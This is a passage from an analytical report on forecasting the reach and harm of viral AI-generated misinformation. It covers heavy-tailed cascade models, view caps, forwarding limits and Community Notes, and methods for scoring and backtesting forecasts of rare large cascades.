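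From this they argue that public debate exaggerates the harm to the average user, because people quote large totals without a denominator. Facebook's estimate that Russian trolls reached up to 126 million Americans is much better known than the estimate that the trolls' posts made up 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. They also think people blame algorithms too much. Most viewers of extreme content on YouTube already held strong views and looked for it, and only 0.4 percent of the site's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. They recommend measuring exposure among the heaviest consumers, where they expect the risk of harm to be greatest.

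Researchers disagree about the reassuring half of this. Scientific American describes a vigorous debate and mentions another commentary in *Nature* that calls online misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that most of the studies identify bad content by the website it came from, few measure what people encounter inside mobile apps, and nearly all cover the United States and Western Europe. In 2020 Facebook spent only 13 percent of its moderation hours on false or misleading content outside the United States, so exposure elsewhere could well be higher.

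The vaccine study's worst headline reached a fifth of Facebook's US users, which is compatible with the small, committed audience found by counting visits to untrustworthy sites. That count leaves out frightening but accurate stories from major newspapers, which reach people who never went looking for them.

A forecast of harm depends on whether views are spread across many people or concentrated among a few. Ten million views of a harmful clip, or of clips like it, could come from 10 million people with one view each or from 100,000 people with 100 views each. If the damage to a person grows with the square root of the number of views, because each repeat has less effect, the first audience suffers ten times as much in total as the second. If repetition draws people in, so that damage grows as views to the power 1.5, the second audience suffers ten times as much as the first. Platforms know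 how many distinct accounts are behind a view count but rarely publish the number, so outside researchers usually have to guess.

### Harm that depends on timing

Some posts cause harm in the minutes before anyone corrects them. On May 22, 2023, a fake picture of smoke rising beside the Pentagon, probably AI-generated, spread on Twitter. Accounts with paid verification badges helped spread it, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. US share prices dipped by less than half a percent and recovered within minutes, after the local fire department said there had been no explosion. In the closest precedent, which didn't involve AI, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 to report explosions at the White House, and US shares briefly lost more than $100 billion in value.

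The net loss in such cases is smaller than the reported figure, because sellers at the bottom lost roughly what buyers gained. Even so, the final size of a cascade is a poor measure of harm. Most people who have seen the Pentagon picture saw it in news reports about the hoax, and those views did no harm.

After a small earthquake in December 2025, an image appeared online showing severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster, in northwest England. It was probably AI-generated too. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, halted trains while staff inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late. The trains stopped because one control room had to take the image seriously, however many other people had seen it. But good timing alone isn't enough to cause harm, as Operation Overload's election posts showed.

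For these harms the useful quantity is reach before correction. A simple model shows why it can have a heavy tail even if no single post is unusual. Suppose the audience of a false report grows exponentially, and a correction arrives at a random moment, equally likely in any minute that has not yet brought one. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that an exponentially growing quantity observed at such a random time follows a power law. Here its tail index works out to

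α = 1.44 × (time the audience takes to double) / (average time until the correction).

If the audience doubles every ten minutes and corrections take ten minutes on average, α is 1.44. If corrections take twenty minutes, α is 0.72, and the average reach before correction would be infinite if audience size had no limit. These values are only a rough guide, because real cascades slow down as they grow and a fire department doesn't answer its phone after a random delay, as the model assumes. Still, the model implies that a forecaster would need records of the early growth of false reports and the time until an authoritative denial, which final view counts don't include.

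### Harm without a cascade

Some of the worst damage from AI-generated content involves no spreading. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues and then transferred about $25 million to the criminals. The deepfakes reached one person. In the earlier invented example, 350 million views produced 3,500 scam victims, who would lose $17.5 million at $5,000 each, less than the loss from this one call.

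Cascade size is the wrong variable for fraud by deepfake call. The expected loss is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average loss per success. Losses per success may well have a heavy tail of their own, since a finance department can transfer far more than a pensioner. Extreme-value methods still work if the analyst applies them to losses in dollars. The α for cascades does not carry over, so the thresholds and tail index have to be estimated from claims or police reports.

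For sexual deepfakes, a forecaster should count victims. The person depicted can be severely harmed when only a few classmates or colleagues see the image, or when someone uses it for blackmail and nobody else sees it. Wider circulation makes the harm worse, but a platform could remove every viral post and still leave almost all of the harm in place. Victim counts have to come from helplines, schools, police and surveys, all of which miss people who never report.

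Many scams fall between the two kinds. A fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment needs a large audience to find its few victims, and the scammer then takes their money through a private conversation. Views are a reasonable basis for forecasting how many victims the video finds, as in the invented example, but the loss per victim depends on what happens after they leave the platform.

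## How much does slowing or capping large cascades reduce the risk?

Platforms limit how far posts can spread and sometimes change those limits suddenly, so a forecast of large cascades has to state which limits it assumes. In April 2020, the messaging app WhatsApp stopped users from sending "highly forwarded" messages, those already forwarded many times, to more than one chat at a time. The number of such messages fell by 70 percent within about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). A forecast based on the March figures would have predicted more than three times the actual number. Data on misleading posts on X have a related problem, because the view counts already include any effect of Community Notes.

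### What a cap does to average reach

Suppose a platform stops every post at c views. Posts that would have stayed below c keep their natural reach X, and all the others end at exactly c, so the average reach is the expected value of the smaller of the two, E[min(X, c)]. This average equals the area under the survival function up to c. For a Pareto tail with minimum m, that gives

E[min(X, c)] = m + ∫ₘᶜ (x/m)^(−α) dx = m × (α − (c/m)^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

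For α above 1, comparing this with the uncapped average shows how much the cap lowers it:

reduction = (c/m)^(1−α) / α.

If every post gets at least 10 views, a cap of 10,000 views (1,000 times the minimum) lowers average reach by about 4.5 percent at α = 1.4 (from 35 views to 33.4) and by 46 percent at α = 1.1 (from 110 to 60). The 46 percent figure assumes that views have no upper limit without the cap. If no post could exceed 300 million views even without the cap, the reduction at α = 1.1 would be 35 percent.

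A cap reduces expected harm far more when harm rises faster than reach. If harm is proportional to reach raised to the power γ, and γ is below α, the cap lowers expected harm by a fraction (γ/α) × (c/m)^(γ−α). If γ is above α, expected harm is infinite without some limit on reach, so the table again assumes a natural limit of 300 million views, with α = 1.4.

| γ | Harm prevented by a cap at 10,000 views | Cap at 100,000 | Cap at 1 million |
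|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 1.2 | 19% | 11% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 99% | 97% |

The benefit of a cap therefore depends heavily on γ and is about as uncertain as the harm itself.

These figures are also based on the assumption that a capped clip gets no further views through copies. A producer who uploads 100 copies could collect a million views under a limit of 10,000 per post, and AI tools make slightly different copies easy to make. To work as calculated, the cap would have to apply to the combined views of all copies of a clip.

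### Limits on forwarding

Most measures used in practice slow a cascade instead of stopping it at a fixed size. In the branching model, r is the average number of further reposts that each repost prompts. Cutting r by 10 percent shrinks the average cascade from 10 posts to 5.3 if r was 0.90, but only from 1.85 to 1.71 if r was 0.46. If r was 1.5, it is still 1.35 after the cut, and the post can keep spreading until there are no new people to reach.

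WhatsApp has gone furthest with such limits. Users could once forward a message to 256 chats at a time, and later to 20. WhatsApp (2018) then tested a lower limit for six months, and in January 2019 it restricted everyone to five. Before it introduced the one-chat rule for highly forwarded messages, the company said its limits had cut total forwarding by 25 percent. This figure is the company's own before-and-after comparison of forwards, and it doesn't measure how many people saw a false message or whether users found another way to send it.

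Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated forwarding limits on networks built from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Indian network had 5,839 groups and about 363,000 users. In the simulation, each member of a group that receives a message may forward it to a limited number of other groups. A limit of five groups slowed the spread at least tenfold compared with a limit of 256, but a message that people were eager to share still reached the whole network.

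That result depends on how long people stay interested. When Melo and colleagues gave messages a limited lifetime, messages that lasted 100 steps reached more than half the users, and those that lasted 150 reached nearly all. About 80 percent of the images in their data circulated for no more than two days. A limit that only delays a message can therefore reduce its final audience, because many messages will stop circulating before they spread as far.

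Slowing a cascade helps most when a correction is on the way. In the earlier model of a false report that grows until someone corrects it, α was 0.72 when the audience doubled every 10 minutes and corrections took 20 minutes on average. If a limit increases the doubling time to 20 minutes, α rises to 1.44. For reports that start with 10 viewers and cannot pass 300 million, average reach before correction falls from about 4,400 people to 33. Real reports don't grow exponentially for that long, so the true gain would be smaller.

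Users can also get around forwarding limits. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 Brazilian political groups and found that users could do so easily. Among duplicates of media labeled as forwarded many times, 59 percent did not carry the label.

### Fast review and friction

For public posts, the most detailed estimates come from Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*. They fitted a model to 10.5 million tweets from 454 "events", or bursts of discussion about false or misleading stories during the 2020 US election. Each event can contain many cascades. The model predicts the number of posts in each five-minute interval from the follower counts of accounts that recently posted, and the effect of those posts fades over time. The researchers then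 used the model to simulate the events with various measures in place.

| Simulated measure | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove everything about the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove everything about the story after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| "Circuit breaker" that lowers virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Prompts that make people 10% less likely to share | 26.4% |
| Modest combination of measures | 53.3% |

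A *circuit breaker* reduces the spread of a fast-rising story without deleting it, for example by suspending recommendations. It looks surprisingly strong in this model because the 10 percent cut applies to virality, which is in an exponent. If virality has raised the number of posts in an interval to 1,000 times the baseline, a 10 percent cut brings that down to 1,000^0.9, or about 500 times. The platform would have to halve the posting rate at once, which is a much bigger intervention than showing the story to 10 percent fewer people. The prompts are closer to the smaller intervention, since the model represents them by removing 10 percent of each poster's followers.

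The first three rows also assume that the platform acts on every event. If it acted on only a random fifth of them, removal after 30 minutes would prevent about 19 percent of posts. The modest combination is more realistic. It applies the circuit breaker to 5 percent of content after two hours, removes a fifth of that content after four hours, bans repeat spreaders, and adds the prompts.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not test any of this on Twitter. They dropped 90 of the 544 candidate events, mostly because the model fitted them poorly, and also removed the long-running story about Dominion voting machines. The dropped events averaged about twice as many posts as the ones they kept. These exclusions matter for tail risk because the model may be least reliable for stories that news coverage prolongs, which are among the largest.

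### What Community Notes achieve

The early evidence on Community Notes seems contradictory. In X's own pilot tests, users who saw a note were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the misleading post. But Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no significant reduction when notes became visible across the platform. They compared tweets that displayed a note with tweets whose proposed notes never appeared. After the US launch in October 2022, retweets of the first group fell by 35.5 percent relative to the second. But retweets of tweets that contributors had marked as *not* misleading, which displayed no note, fell by 39.5 percent on the same comparison, so something other than the notes was probably responsible.

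Both findings can be right, because the pilot measured people who saw a note and the later study measured a post's total engagement. Notes took more than two days on average to appear, while a tweet typically gets half its views within about 80 minutes.

Later studies followed individual posts over time. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a displayed note cuts subsequent reposts by 62 percent. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 6,757 posts that received notes with a weighted average of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Posts gained 46.1 percent fewer reposts than expected after a note appeared, but only 11.6 percent fewer over their whole life, and this lifetime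 reduction depended heavily on how quickly the note appeared.

| Time until the note appeared | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Views fell much less than reposts, by 13.5 percent after the note and 5.5 percent in total. People who see a note largely stop endorsing the post, but the platform keeps showing it. The two percentages imply that about 59 percent of views came before the note. Even if every note appeared immediately, the same effect on later views would prevent only about 13.5 percent of exposure.

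Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by a similar percentage for the most popular posts, so notes seem to shift the tail without capping it. At α = 1.4, a 5.5 percent fall in views means about 8 percent fewer noted posts above any large size. That is small compared with the eightfold range in the forecasts from Facebook data. The effect may be somewhat stronger for AI-generated posts, since reposts fell more for posts with images or videos, and most for posts that note writers flagged as altered media or misleading satire.

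AI-generated videos wait longer for a first note than miscaptioned videos, a median of 11.3 hours compared with 9.1 in the data of Chrysidis and colleagues. Notes that succeed then take a median of another 6.2 hours to collect ratings, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). Posts with displayed notes get half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about 6.25 hours. If reposting fades at a steady rate, roughly 70 percent of it is over before anyone writes a note on a typical AI-generated video, compared with 64 percent for a miscaptioned one. However, notes on AI-generated videos reach a verdict more often, for 36 percent of posts compared with 30 percent.

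Note publication does not seem to have sped up much since. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes 9 percent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and that Meta publishes 6 percent. AI tools can now write notes, so human rating is the bottleneck. Laprevotte's alternative publication rule would show notes a median of only 0.9 hours sooner, but it would publish 35,945 notes that X did not, about 4 percent of those proposed.

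Reusing notes could save more time. X can already show a note about an image or video on other posts with matching media, which suits AI-generated clips that circulate in many copies. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, tested reusing X's notes on Bluesky for written claims and found that 48 percent of the matching Bluesky posts appeared after X had a helpful note. Their automatic matching was wrong about one time in four, and they excluded claims that depended on images or videos.

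Notes also don't appear to reduce the supply of misleading posts. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts were publicly corrected by a note with users whose posts had a proposed note that stayed hidden, and found no clear difference in their later posts.

### Late action and false alarms

When a platform relies on a peeking prediction, more people see the post during the review. Suppose review starts at 10,000 views and takes two hours, while the audience doubles every 30 minutes. The post has 160,000 views when the platform acts. Setting c = 160,000 in the cap formula, the cap reduces average reach by 1.5 percent instead of 4.5 percent at α = 1.4, and by 35 percent instead of 46 percent at α = 1.1.

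Automatically pausing every post at the threshold would avoid this overshoot, but it would catch many legitimate posts. Among a billion posts with α = 1.4, of which 1 percent are harmful and spread like the rest, about 63,000 pass 10,000 views, and only 630 of those are harmful. If a detector catches 90 percent of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, the platform pauses about 570 harmful posts and 3,100 harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 100,000 views cuts the number of posts to check to about 2,500, but lets each harmful post reach ten times as many people first.

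### The objection from lawful speech

Most posts that go viral are lawful, and many are useful. When WhatsApp tightened its forwarding limit in 2020, it noted that people also forward helpful information, jokes and prayers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that removing content makes private companies the judges of what is true.

A cap or circuit breaker restricts amplification but leaves the post online. Facebook introduced such a tool in 2020, according to *Social media for public health*. Leaving the post online preserves more of the audience for an account with many followers than for an unknown account on a recommendation feed, where amplification provides nearly the whole audience.

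Another reply is to apply the same friction to everyone, as WhatsApp does, so that nobody has to judge the content. That removes the risk of bias but burdens all users. Notes burden speech least, since they add information and let the author decide whether to keep the post up. Authors were 32 percent more likely to delete a post with a public note than one with only a private note, according to the University of Rochester. But milder measures may achieve less. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that system-wide measures could be more effective, while measures aimed at individuals have fewer consequences for free expression.

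A permanent cap on views is hard to justify if α is about 1.4 and harm is proportional to reach, because it would restrict every lawful post that goes viral to prevent about 5 percent of the harm. A pause of about an hour on unconfirmed reports of an explosion or a bank failure is easier to defend because it affects few posts and a short delay can prevent much of the damage. The pause would still delay some true warnings, so the platform would need people on duty who could lift it quickly.

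## How can a forecast of rare events be checked?

Evidence for checking a forecast of very large cascades may take years to arrive, and it is often weak when it does. For a billion original posts on Twitter, the expected number of cascades above a million posts was 0.6 under the power law with α = 1.4 and 0.02 under the lognormal fitted to the same data. A year with a billion posts and no such cascade would have a probability of 55 percent under the power law and 98 percent under the lognormal, so it would favor the lognormal by less than two to one.

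Average errors have the opposite problem, because one event can dominate them. Suppose views follow a power law with α = 1.4 and a minimum of 10, and a forecaster predicts the true average of 35 views for each of a million posts. The largest post has a 5 percent chance of passing 1.6 million views. A post that large would account for more than 90 percent of the total squared error. Collecting more posts doesn't help, since the expected squared error is infinite when α is 2 or less.

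### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasts only after something has gone wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this rewards forecasters who always predict disaster.

Suppose that in 5 weeks out of 100, an AI-generated video passes 10 million views. One forecaster gives a 5 percent chance every week. A more skilled forecaster gives 30 percent to ten weeks that look risky and 2.2 percent to the rest. Three of the five events fall in those ten weeks. A third forecaster gives 90 percent every week. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

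| Forecaster | Average score, the 5 weeks with a hit | Average score, all 100 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 0.90 | 0.048 |
| 30% in ten risky weeks, 2.2% in the rest | 0.68 | 0.041 |
| Always 90% | 0.01 | 0.77 |

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 cases. One forecaster used all the available information, and another added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. The first had the lower average error over all cases (0.64 against 2.51), but the second did better among the largest 5 percent of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). The reversal also appeared in real forecasts of US growth and inflation. When the researchers scored only the most extreme tenth of quarters, the best model lost its lead, and all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

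A forecaster scored only on posts that pass a million views does best by forecasting as if every post will, because false alarms are never scored. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that scoring only these posts makes even a well-calibrated forecast look too low.

The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict, as they are for single posts. A platform that reviews only its viral fakes will nearly always find that its model gave them a low probability of going viral, even if the model is good. Grouping posts by forecast instead of by outcome avoids this problem. The platform can take every post that the model gave a one-in-1,000 chance of going viral, including those that barely spread, and check whether about one in 1,000 did.

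### Scores that reward honest forecasts

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is proper for a yes-or-no event. For a forecast of a whole distribution, the *continuous ranked probability score* adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the size is at most z, y is the actual size, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. To emphasize large posts, the analyst can include only thresholds z above some size r. Small posts still affect the score, because a forecast that gave them a high chance of passing r scores worse. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this tail-weighted score again ranked the honest forecaster first, with 0.018 compared with 0.575 for the exaggerator.

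The weighted score fails when r is larger than anything in the data. No post has passed r, so the forecaster who gave the smallest probability gets the best score. In the Twitter example, a forecaster who used the lognormal would beat one who used the power law in 55 percent of years, even if the power law were exactly right. Lerch and colleagues saw the same problem in samples of 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution, where their tests increasingly favored a forecast whose tail was too light as they raised the threshold. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that evaluating forecasts of rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

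No proper score can fully solve this. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that a forecast with a completely wrong tail index can have an expected score as close as you like to that of the true distribution. For example, if the true distribution has α = 1.6, a forecast that mixes in one part in a million of a distribution with α = 0.9 has a tail index of 0.9 and an infinite mean, but almost the same expected score. However, the theorem applies to unbounded sizes, and a finite audience limits how large a cascade can get. A forecaster can therefore check the forecast at the sizes that matter instead of trying to prove the tail index.

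### Counting exceedances at several thresholds

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the vaccine study, propose such a check in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. It treats the number of large events and their size separately. For the number, the analyst divides the observed exceedances of a threshold by the sum of the forecast probabilities:

occurrence ratio = (posts above the threshold) / (sum of forecast probabilities of passing it).

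If the probabilities for 10,000 posts add up to 40 and 52 posts pass the threshold, the ratio of observed to expected posts is 1.3, which is near the edge of what chance alone would produce. To check severity, the analyst finds where each large post falls within the forecast distribution of sizes above the threshold. If the forecast is right, about a tenth of the large posts should fall in each tenth of that distribution. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) also separates occurrence from severity.

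Allen and colleagues tried the check on 81,548 rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. A model with a light-tailed logistic distribution had an average CRPS about 1 percent better than one with an extreme-value distribution, so it would have won the usual comparison. But its forecasts for heavy rain were badly wrong. The extreme-value model forecast heavy rain much better, though it also failed some of the formal tests.

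Allen and colleagues also prove that if the forecast is the same distribution for every case, the occurrence ratio at increasingly high thresholds is enough to check its tail. A forecaster who uses one tail curve for a whole stream of posts can therefore check it by counting the posts whose cascades exceed each of several sizes.

### Does a single-number forecast mean anything?

In June 2020, the organizers of a debate on COVID-19 forecasts asked John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist, and Nassim Taleb to publish their views at the same time, according to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020). Both thought forecasting had failed, but for different reasons. Each then wrote a longer paper with colleagues for the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

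Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) blame the failure of COVID-19 forecasts on bad data, wrong assumptions and a lack of checking in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in the month after the US state of Georgia reopened, but the actual number was 896. They want better data, full probability distributions and constant comparison of forecasts with results.

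Taleb and colleagues think it was a mistake to ask for a single number. Pandemic deaths have such a heavy tail that nearly every observation lies far from the mean, so a point forecast would describe the risk poorly even if it came true. They argue that one success can't validate a model, though one extreme event can refute it. They recommend estimating the tail itself and acting early, while action is still cheap.

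Ioannidis and colleagues reply that no serious modeler relies on a single number for a skewed quantity. They also object that the 72 epidemics behind Taleb's tail estimate are a sample of the most famous outbreaks. Taleb and colleagues answer that extreme-value theory is designed to study extremes, and that their estimate of α stayed stable when they repeatedly drew 30 of the 72 epidemics at random.

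That reply is only partly convincing. Leaving out outbreaks below the threshold doesn't harm a tail estimate, but leaving out many just above it makes the tail look heavier. Random draws from the recorded epidemics can't reveal unrecorded ones. The same question applies to estimates for AI-generated posts that rely on fact-checked posts.

Both sides rightly reject forecasting a heavy-tailed quantity with a single number, but they disagree about whether forecasting a distribution is worth the trouble. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) and concluded that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". Later results support his point about distributional forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. During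 the growth phases of three large waves, the 95 percent intervals contained the actual number less than half the time. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same.

We know about those failures only because the teams published forecasts that others could check. Taleb's rule of thumb against predicting averages still allows forecasts of how many AI-generated posts will pass a size that many posts have already passed. In the accepted version of their paper, Ioannidis and colleagues concede that extreme-value methods may be useful before a threat arrives and in its early stages, but say these methods matter less as data accumulate.

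### A forecast that can fail

The model question below is specific enough that two people with the same data should reach nearly the same answer.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Platform | Public posts on X that contain an image or a video |
| Period | Posts published from January 1 to June 30, 2027 |
| Size measure | The view count shown on the post 30 days after publication |
| Thresholds | 10, 30 and 100 million views |
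| AI origin | Two people examine every post above 10 million views separately, and a third decides if they disagree |
| Copies | Each post counts, and the reviewers also record the number of distinct clips |
| Assumed rules | The view-counting and ranking rules in force on the day of the forecast |

Human reviewers are slow, but automatic detectors make too many mistakes to be used alone. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate of the six detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues tested, caught 55 percent of AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 15 percent of real ones. If 100 of 1,000 large posts contain AI-generated images, it would flag 55 of them and 135 others, for a total of 190. Newer detectors may do better, but the forecaster would have to measure their error rates on recent images.

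As an invented example, suppose 60 AI-generated posts passed 10 million views in the previous half-year. The forecaster assumes α = 1.4 with a standard error of 0.1, and a typical error of 30 percent in the rate because volume and ranking may change. Adding chance variation gives the following forecasts.

| Threshold | Expected posts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million views | 60 | 28 to 104 |
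| 30 million views | 13 | 4 to 25 |
| 100 million views | 2.4 | 0 to 7 |

The forecaster has to state in advance what evidence would refute the forecast. One count outside its 95 percent interval is only a warning, because a good forecaster will miss one time in 20. If the forecaster repeats the exercise every half-year, two misses in four at the same threshold would be reasonable grounds for rejecting the method, because that would happen by chance only about 1.4 percent of the time. A count of zero above 100 million would not refute the forecast, because the forecast gives that outcome a probability of about 13 percent.

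A forecaster could avoid being wrong by giving an interval from zero to 1,000, so the score has to penalize wide intervals. A standard score for a 95 percent interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the actual number falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If 110 posts pass 10 million views, the interval of 28 to 104 scores 76 + 40 × 6 = 316, and the interval of zero to 1,000 scores 1,000. The forecast should also score better than a simple baseline, such as last year's count with its own 95 percent interval.

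Forecasters should publish the rules for testing a forecast before the data arrive. The teams in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* followed a protocol that was publicly registered on October 8, 2020, four days before the first forecasts. Nobody could then adjust the test when the teams' intervals turned out too narrow overall.

The assumed rules matter because a forecast can change what it predicts. If X reads a forecast of 60 viral fakes, slows their spread and ends up with 20, the forecast may still have been right about what would have happened without the change. Taleb and colleagues make this point about pandemic warnings. The forecaster can publish one forecast for unchanged rules and another that allows for a change, and record what the platform did.

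### How many large posts it takes to check α

For the Hill estimator, the standard error of α is about α/√k with k posts above the threshold. To tell α = 1.2 from α = 1.5, the gap of 0.3 should be at least two standard errors, so

k = (2α / 0.3)².

Under the two-standard-error rule, telling a tail index of 1.2 from one of 1.5 takes 64 posts if the true value is 1.2 and 100 if it is 1.5. But with exactly 100 posts, an analyst would rule out the wrong value only about half the time, because the estimate varies by chance. Succeeding four times out of five takes roughly 150 to 175 posts. A generalized Pareto fit takes more than 400 even for the two-standard-error rule.

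In the example forecast, collecting 100 posts above 10 million views would take ten months, and collecting 100 above 100 million would take about 21 years. Near-copies make the wait longer. An analyst can therefore test α within about a year at view counts where posts are common, but has to assume that the same slope continues at higher counts.

### What breaks a backtest

A *backtest* applies a forecasting method to past data and compares its forecasts with what happened next. It works only if the data measure the same thing throughout.

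A new ranking system can change both the rate of large posts and the tail exponent α, so a backtest that spans the change combines data from two different distributions. The analyst can test each period separately, but then has fewer large posts in each. A change in how a platform counts views is easier to miss. If a platform starts to count a view as soon as a video begins to play, and all view counts rise by half, then at α = 1.4 the number of posts above any fixed large size rises by 76 percent, even though no more people are watching.

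Outside researchers may also lose access to the data they need to repeat a test. X effectively ended free access to its API, the interface through which programs collect posts, in February 2026 for all but public-utility apps, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026) reports that the earlier system had flat-rate plans at $200 and $5,000. X's *How billing works* says that prices may differ between recent posts and the full archive, and lists complete data access as an enterprise option. A small project may now pay less, but anyone who wants to count every post above 10 million views would probably need an enterprise contract.

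Community Notes data remain public, and Chrysidis and colleagues designed their method to run on each new release. A forecaster without a contract could use it, but only for questions about AI-generated posts that received notes.

Forecasts are harder to check on TikTok, which opens its Research API only to approved researchers in the United States and Europe. When Jeon and colleagues requested random samples through the API, they received about a tenth of the videos they asked for and could not verify that the samples were random. Two scraping tools agreed much better on named accounts, where 71 percent of all the videos found appeared in both sets. The official API returned few of the same videos as either tool, so the choice of tool still matters. Even so, a forecast for a fixed list of AI-generated channels is easier to check than one for a hashtag.

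Posts disappear over time as they are deleted or their accounts are suspended. A two-year dataset collected today is therefore missing more posts from the first year than from the second, so the number of large posts seems to rise even if it was constant. A backtest should use records saved soon after publication.

Weaker detection has the opposite effect. If the true number of AI-generated images had stayed the same from early 2023 to late 2025, the falling hit rate of the detector RINE would have made it seem to drop by almost half. A forecaster who trusted those counts might conclude that a correct forecast of constant numbers had been far too high. Every backtest therefore needs a sample of images of known origin from each period to correct the counts for the detector's errors in that period.

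### Expert judgment and stress scenarios

Past counts can't show how likely X is to change its ranking system next spring. People who follow the company can estimate the probability, and their estimates can be checked with the Brier score over many such questions. Suppose they give a 20 percent chance to a change that would double the number of viral fakes. The expected number of fakes with more than 10 million views then rises from 60 to 72, and the upper end of the interval rises much more. Because the Brier score doesn't measure the size of losses, it is better to ask experts about conditions such as ranking changes and use the tail model for the sizes.

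A stress scenario describes a severe event in detail without claiming that it is likely. Ioannidis and colleagues object that there is no single worst case to prepare for, since a planner could always choose a rarer one, and that each level of preparation has a cost. A useful scenario should therefore include a rough probability and the cost of the response.

A drill can also produce evidence before such an event occurs. If a fake report of a bank failure starts with 1,000 viewers and its audience doubles every ten minutes, it reaches 8,000 viewers after half an hour and about 4 million after two hours. A platform and a bank can rehearse this scenario and measure how long they take to pause the post and publish a denial.
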